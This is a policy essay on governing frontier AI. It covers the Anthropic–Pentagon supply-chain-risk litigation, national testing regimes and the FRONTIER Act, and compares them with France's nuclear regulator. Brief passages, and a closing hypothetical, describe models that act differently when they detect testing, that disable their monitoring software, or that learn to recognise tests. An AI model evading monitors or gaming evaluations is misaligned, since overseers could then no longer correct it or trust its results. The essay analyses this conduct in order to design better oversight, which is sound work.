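American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

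That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Claude within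 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon held that an elected government and its commanders decide how to fight, within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Government lawyers later argued that the government could no longer trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models because of the company's criticism in the press.

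Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what its technology could do safely. Its lawyer argued that if the Pentagon was dissatisfied, it could choose not to buy Claude, and that the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures before using the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

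The Pentagon had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the dispute went to two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the label in March | Refused to pause the label in April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
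| Main reason | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | "Ample support" for finding a security risk |

The California court found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. It had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because that law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The court concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

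The Washington judges gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, as MeriTalk reported. In September, the majority upheld the decision to exclude Claude. The two rulings rest on different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the judges disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's reasons.

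The Pentagon said on 3 September that Anthropic was still labelled a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November Morse thought a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

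The Pentagon's general principle is sound, since few people would want a supplier to be able to switch off military equipment in wartime. But Anthropic could not do this, and the government did much more than find another supplier. Whatever the final ruling, other developers have seen that objecting to a military use can have consequences far worse than losing one contract.

The dispute also shows that a developer's own limits can do little to constrain the government. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was following its limits, and the Pentagon had other suppliers with fewer conditions. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could probably have replaced Amodei before the disagreement reached a court.

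### Who could stop a release?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's main body for testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have voluntarily let it test their models for security (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a second voluntary system, in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on their skill at cyberattack and defence. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the agency that screens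 these models also has reasons to want them for its own work.

In September the heads of several leading AI developers signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord gives no public body the right to act on any problems an auditor might find.

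Some American states have passed binding AI laws. California's, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them release a model without the state's permission.

OpenAI is one of two developers that have proposed stronger federal rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress give CAISI a permanent legal basis and, once CAISI has enough expertise, make its evaluations compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. A French reactor, by contrast, cannot start until the regulator agrees.

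Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. This threshold wouldn't make smaller harms lawful, so Ackerman's description of it as permission to harm up to 50 people seems unfair. But the threshold leaves out many risks that a nuclear regulator would consider serious.

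The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These enforcement powers date from August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need advance approval, so the Commission would normally act after a release. It has some independence from national governments, since the French government can't order it to be lenient with Mistral. But it also funds and promotes European AI, which gives it its own conflict of interest.

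The British government set up its AI Security Institute inside the science ministry, with no statutory powers. It tests models by agreement with their developers and can't stop a release. A minister could close it or change its work without asking Parliament.

China has the strongest controls on AI before release, at least on paper. Rules from 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and an official filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can ask about the training data and algorithms, and can have a service suspended. But the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so it cannot resist the government. Its rules also mostly address the content that models produce.

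| | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | CAISI, with the NSA for cyber risks | European Commission's AI Office | AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration |
| Legal basis | Executive order and voluntary agreements | AI Act | Voluntary agreements | 2023 rules on generative AI |
| Power to stop a release | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | None | Can refuse or suspend public services |
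| Access to models | Voluntary | Can demand it | Voluntary | Can demand information |
| Answers to | Commerce and defence secretaries | The Commission | Science minister | Party and state leadership |
| Defence and national security | Separate policy, partly secret | Outside the Act if that is the only use | No legal powers to exempt | Outside the 2023 rules if not offered to the public |

The last row of the table matters most for a state-run laboratory. The European Act doesn't cover AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The American memorandum of June calls for a separate policy on national security systems and a classified annex. The Chinese rules don't cover a model that its developer never offers to the public. A government could therefore build a very capable model, use it only for its own purposes, and avoid most of the oversight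 that applies to companies. As with the weapons plants in France and the United States, the projects that the state controls most closely would get the least outside scrutiny.

Rules about release would also not cover what happens inside the laboratory. OpenAI proposes periodic outside assessments of the models developers use internally and of how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. Inspectors making similar assessments of a government laboratory would need security clearances and a legal right of access that the laboratory's minister couldn't withdraw.

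## Does the French precedent carry over to AI?

A government that owned a frontier AI developer could point to France and promise that an independent regulator would keep the project safe. The promise relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The ASN imposed real costs on firms that the state owned.
2. It could do this because its commissioners had secure terms, it could stop a reactor, it had its own experts, it published its findings, and it applied technical standards that EDF had already accepted.
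3. A government can build the same features for AI.
4. Nothing about a national AI project would defeat them.

### What the French record can support

The ASN imposed costs on EDF at Tricastin and over the Flamanville welds, but they were modest for a company of EDF's size. EDF lost only about 1.5% of a year's nuclear output in the Tricastin shutdown, and the ASN never made a decision that threatened the company's survival. An AI developer may earn much of its income from one or two models, so an order to withdraw its best one would hurt it far more.

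It's harder to tell which features made the difference, because the ASN had nearly all of them from the start. The power to refuse permission was surely essential. The agreed standards probably were too, because the commissioners didn't have to invent one during a dispute over welds or earthquakes.

The evidence that secure terms of office matter is weaker, since the inspectors made EDF replace its reactor vessel lids while they still answered to ministers. Secure terms may matter most in a confrontation that France hasn't yet had.

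The list also omits the country's ability to manage without a reactor for a while. The ASN was more flexible when electricity was short, as in January 2017, so its firmness depended partly on that ability.

### Building the same features for AI

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted for the House in July 2026, is the most detailed American plan among recent bills, but it is not law. The table compares the French features with their nearest AI counterparts.

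| French feature | Nearest counterpart in AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure terms for commissioners | None at the main AI bodies | Possible in Europe, largely ruled out in the United States |
| Power to stop | Withdrawal of a model from the market (EU); emergency orders (FRONTIER Act) | In force in the EU, only proposed in the United States |
| Own experts | CAISI's evaluators; licensed private verifiers | CAISI's tests are voluntary, and the verifiers are only proposed |
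| Published findings | Developers' safety reports; redacted audits | Some American states require reports |
| Agreed standards | Developers' own safety plans | Binding in places, but developers write them |

The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so a developer could owe as much each day as the largest French administrative fine.

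In other ways the power is weaker than the ASN's. EDF had to prove that its welds were safe, whereas the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The Secretary is also a member of the government. If that government owned the developer, the Secretary's power would be closer to the French minister's power to suspend a reactor than to the ASN's power to refuse one. A separate bipartisan bill has the same drawback. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

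*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual route to requiring advance approval. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit evidence that each run was acceptably safe, and eventually need approval both to train and to release a model. Only companies that complied could build up large stocks of advanced chips. This limit on chips would work much like the ASN's control over loading fuel, provided the body in charge of the chips didn't also answer to the developer's owner.

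France protected its commissioners by statute, and other European countries could do the same for an AI regulator. The United States has much less room to do so. In June 2026, in a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't stop the President from firing the heads of agencies with executive power at will, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports, but a body that licensed AI models would probably look more like the trade commission than like a central bank. Even if an American AI regulator had all the other French features, the President could still fire its chair over an unwelcome decision.

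Requiring approval before a model can go ahead would limit the damage from dismissing commissioners, because the President would still have to find successors willing to approve it. If a model can go ahead unless somebody objects, the developer can proceed even when the commission is empty. OpenAI's proposal is closer to this second system, since a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A government could therefore loosen the rule by cutting CAISI's budget.

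CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, and developers sometimes give it models with reduced safeguards so that it can look for dangers, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Federal testing also has support outside the administration. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes it (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

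Evaluators have an easier job than France's nuclear experts in one respect, because they can run the same test on a model thousands of times without damaging it, while Areva had to cut up spare domes to learn about the steel in the Flamanville vessel. But CAISI depends on what developers agree to show it. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed private verifiers access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. Each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, however, which would have a reason to be agreeable in order to keep its client. The bill tries to limit this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly official report on the verifiers' independence. Under France's simpler arrangement, EDF had to contribute to the IRSN's costs and couldn't take its business elsewhere.

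Standards are the hardest feature to copy. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make large developers follow their own published safety plans, much as EDF had to keep its promise about the Flamanville pipes. But EDF's promise was part of a government decree that EDF couldn't change, whereas a developer could rewrite its plan, within minimum requirements, and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

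The bill also treats a model as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A government that owned the model could count victory over a rival among the benefits and use it to justify almost any risk. American reactor designers face a more definite test, because they must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Publication should be easier to arrange. The FRONTIER Act requires redacted audit reports, and OpenAI would have developers disclose evaluators' findings and their own responses. In both cases the company would have some control over the wording. The ASN wrote and published its own inspection letters, which is a better approach.

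### Secrecy and military use

A national AI project would probably be much more secret than a power station. Belfield expects that protecting a model from foreign spies might require vetting staff intrusively and having them work in windowless rooms without their own phones. The Manhattan Project went further and hid its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

Inspectors of a secret AI project can hold security clearances, as those at America's weapons plants do, and legislators can read reports that the public can't. This would preserve inspection but lose most of the benefit of publication. When the French energy ministry wrote to the ASN about electricity supply in 2017, the letters appeared in the ASN's published decisions, but few people would learn of similar letters about a secret project.

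Military purpose also creates a legal gap. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The bill's main duties apply only to developers with large revenues, and a laboratory funded entirely by public money might have none. A wholly state-run project could therefore fall outside most of the bill while building the same kind of model as a regulated company. France's exception for defence sites works similarly.

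AI may be easier than nuclear power to divide between civil and military regulators. A developer usually trains one general model and then adapts it to different uses. A civil regulator could assess the general model before the armed forces received a copy, and leave decisions about its military use to commanders. This arrangement would fail if the government trained a model for the military from the start, so the law would have to cover all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose.

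### Rival states and short deadlines

EDF's delays at Flamanville were expensive and deprived France of electricity, but they didn't give another country a military advantage. In AI, ministers may believe that a few months will decide which state dominates, and this would give them a stronger reason to press a regulator than the need for electricity did.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that governments can misjudge such races. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the officials who track rivals from the teams that build the model, because the builders gain from exaggerating the threat. The safety regulator should also see the estimates before accepting them as a reason to hurry.

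The closest French parallel is the winter of 2022–2023, but EDF took the lead in keeping its cracked reactors shut down, and nobody had to overrule a government that wanted them restarted.

Speed is a related problem. The ASN spent more than two years on the Flamanville vessel, longer than Belfield expected a generation of AI models to last. A regulator working at that pace would be judging obsolete models. But the ASN took that long to grant an approval, whereas its commissioners ordered the Tricastin shutdown within a day of hearing EDF. A slow approval mainly hurts the applicant, who therefore has good reason to produce better evidence earlier. The danger is that impatient ministers will set a deadline after which an application is approved automatically if the regulator has not ruled on it.

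### Measuring the danger

The Flamanville experts could calculate when a crack would spread through steel, but nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that an AI model will escape its developer's control. Tests can also mislead, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that developers can't yet write a complete safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

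Even the legal terms in AI proposals are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology compares "critical safety incident" with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

A regulator can still act when measurement is poor if the burden of proof is on the developer, as it was on EDF for the Flamanville welds, because the developer then has to resolve any uncertainty. Under the FRONTIER Act, that burden would fall mostly on the Secretary, who would need to establish an imminent catastrophe using the same poor measurements.

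But if a regulator refused every model because nobody could prove any of them safe, ministers would soon abolish the regulator. It would have to accept imperfect evidence and decide for itself how much was enough, without the settled standards that supported the ASN. This lack of standards is probably the difference between reactors and AI that most weakens the precedent, and better law alone won't remove it.

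### Stopping a model

A regulator can close a reactor and check that it stays closed. This is harder with an AI model, because somebody can copy the file. Still, an episode in June 2026 showed that a government can stop a model very quickly.

On 12 June the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers that day.

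The procedure was less impressive. The ASN gave reasons for its orders, but the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards, and considered it minor. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued, with an obvious interest in doing so, that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

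On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring its customers' access the next day (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). For a few days, parts of the government could use a model that it was still keeping from the public. A state that owned the model would be at least as tempted to exempt itself from such controls.

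The quick shutdown was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once somebody steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody can recall them. A regulator therefore has to act before release, and it also has to know what a laboratory is doing internally. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing a forbidden calculation from a permitted one.

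Belfield proposes monitoring the equipment. By 2030 the largest training run might use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as three reactors like Flamanville 3 produce, and a site of that size would be hard to hide. Auditors could also send coded queries to randomly chosen chips and check whether they respond in time. A late response would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but it would not show what the chip was computing, so the regulator would still need people inside the laboratory.

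### Depending on one project

EDF could lose four reactors for ten weeks and still supply nearly all its usual electricity, but a government with a single leading AI project might have no equally good substitute for its newest model. A country that used one model for everything would face an extreme form of the French problem of generic defects.

Old models can serve as spare capacity. When a regulator refuses a new model, its predecessor normally keeps running, so users miss an improvement but keep the service. This makes refusal easier than it was for French reactors. The older models don't help if they turn out to have the same fault, and they help less if the government wants the new model for an advantage over a rival. A government could also buy from several developers, but a centralised project would tend to remove that option.

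### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the American government took direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but proposes seven safeguards. The most important is a board of civilian technical experts with binding powers from Congress.

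The board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new scale and what it could use the model for internally. The technical teams would need the board's approval before training began, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and whenever they wanted to give the model more access. Each approval would require a supermajority.

This arrangement is stricter than the French system in two ways. First, the ASN ruled on the Flamanville vessel after EDF had installed it, whereas this board would vote before the project had spent most of the money. Second, the French President appoints three of the five commissioners, enough for a majority, whereas any two members of an American board of five could block a model if approval needed four votes.

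The President could order a halt, but only the board could end a long one. The board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others, although Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two overlap.

The weak point is the board's membership. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing members the same way as those of the body that advises on America's weapons plants, which is down to one member because the President hasn't filled the other seats. The proposal also predates the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals. A board without enough members couldn't approve anything, so a President in a hurry would have to fill the seats, but could choose people who favoured speed.

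Other safeguards address the late reporting of faults to the regulator, a problem France never solved. EDF knew about the bad welds for eighteen months before it told the ASN. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any technician who saw an urgent danger could halt a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. A longer pause would need approval from senior staff. Employees could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and the law would protect them from retaliation. Obernolte and Trahan included whistleblower protections in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none.

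The plan's audit and risk teams would belong to the project. The French record is a reason to avoid this, since Areva found the altered files at its own forge only after the ASN demanded a deeper review. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a special inspector general with the power to demand documents, which would be closer to the French model. Qualified people might be hard to find, since the project could already have recruited most of the developers' staff.

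The remaining safeguards have no real French counterpart. They are the separate group that tracks rivals, research on ways to verify international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. France had no need for a version of those limits, because EDF's reactors were not used to design later ones.

### A partnership with allies

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and prefers a partnership of the United States, allied governments and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme.

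| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A rank of 1 is the best. The ranks are one scholar's judgements, not measurements. They add up to 16 for both the national and private projects, compared with 10 for the allied project, so the national project does no better overall than the private one.

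The American government would still make the main decisions. Allies would have a right to be consulted and could leave if unhappy. Consultation alone would give them little influence, as the ASN found with decisions that belonged to ministers. Threatening to withdraw money or chips could give them more. In 2017 the European Commission made Areva's rescue depend partly on the ASN's verdict. Allies could similarly refuse to pay for a new model until an independent regulator had approved it.

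The Areva case also shows the risk, because the state paid before the ASN gave its final opinion. Allies would need to hold back their money until the regulator had finished its review.

Belfield suggests that an international AI agency could oversee the partnership. No single government would own the agency, which is an advantage over any national regulator. But Japan's nuclear regulator received a friendly international review four years before Fukushima, so an agency that could only visit and comment would add little.

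### A failed test and a rival's launch

Suppose a government owns half of an AI laboratory that has a new model ready for release. Under the laboratory's safety plan, the model must never switch off the software that monitors it. It switches the software off three times in 200 test tasks. Engineers retrain the model and repeat the test with no failures. Intelligence officials expect a rival state to release a similar model in two weeks.

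The clean result is weaker than it looks. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that still failed at the original rate of 1.5% would pass all 200 trials about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that would be weak evidence if the retraining had only made the model better at recognising the test.

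Under a French-style authority, the laboratory can't release the model without permission. The authority's experts run the longer test themselves, with tasks the laboratory hasn't seen. The minister can write to the commissioners about the rival but can't instruct them. The commissioners would probably refuse permission for now, because the delay is short and, as with the Flamanville welds, has a clear end. They might let a small group of monitored users have the model first, a compromise like the two extra weeks the ASN gave one Tricastin reactor in 2017. A government that couldn't accept this would have to change the law openly or, in the United States, replace the commissioners.

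It would be harder for the authority to refuse if officials persuaded it that a two-week delay would lose the race for good. Refusing would then be less like the French refusal over the welds and more like rejecting the Flamanville vessel, which might have ended the project. The French record is much less reassuring about such a case.

An advisory board can recommend waiting for the longer test, but the minister can reject the advice immediately. Publicity might make a rejection embarrassing, but the test results would probably be secret. The board would matter mainly to a minister who already had doubts and wanted support for a delay.

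Under self-regulation, the laboratory's director decides whether to launch, and the minister is half-owner of the laboratory. The same organisation wrote the safety plan, ran the test and can amend the plan. The private shareholders might worry about being sued, but a late launch would also lose them money. A technician's right to halt training would not help, because the training is already over.

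| | French-style authority | Advisory board | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commissioners | Minister | Director, under the owners |
| If nobody acts | The model stays unreleased | The laboratory can release it | The laboratory can release it |
| How the government gets its way | Changes the law or the commissioners | Rejects the advice | Speaks to the director |
| Likely result | A delay or a restricted release | Release on time, after a warning | Release on time |

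The FRONTIER Act would fall between the first two arrangements in the table. If the laboratory were large enough to need a verifier, and the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then block the release for 45 days, more than enough time for 30,000 trials. But three failures in 200 tasks, followed by a clean test, might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would also be part of the government that owned half the laboratory and wanted to beat the rival.
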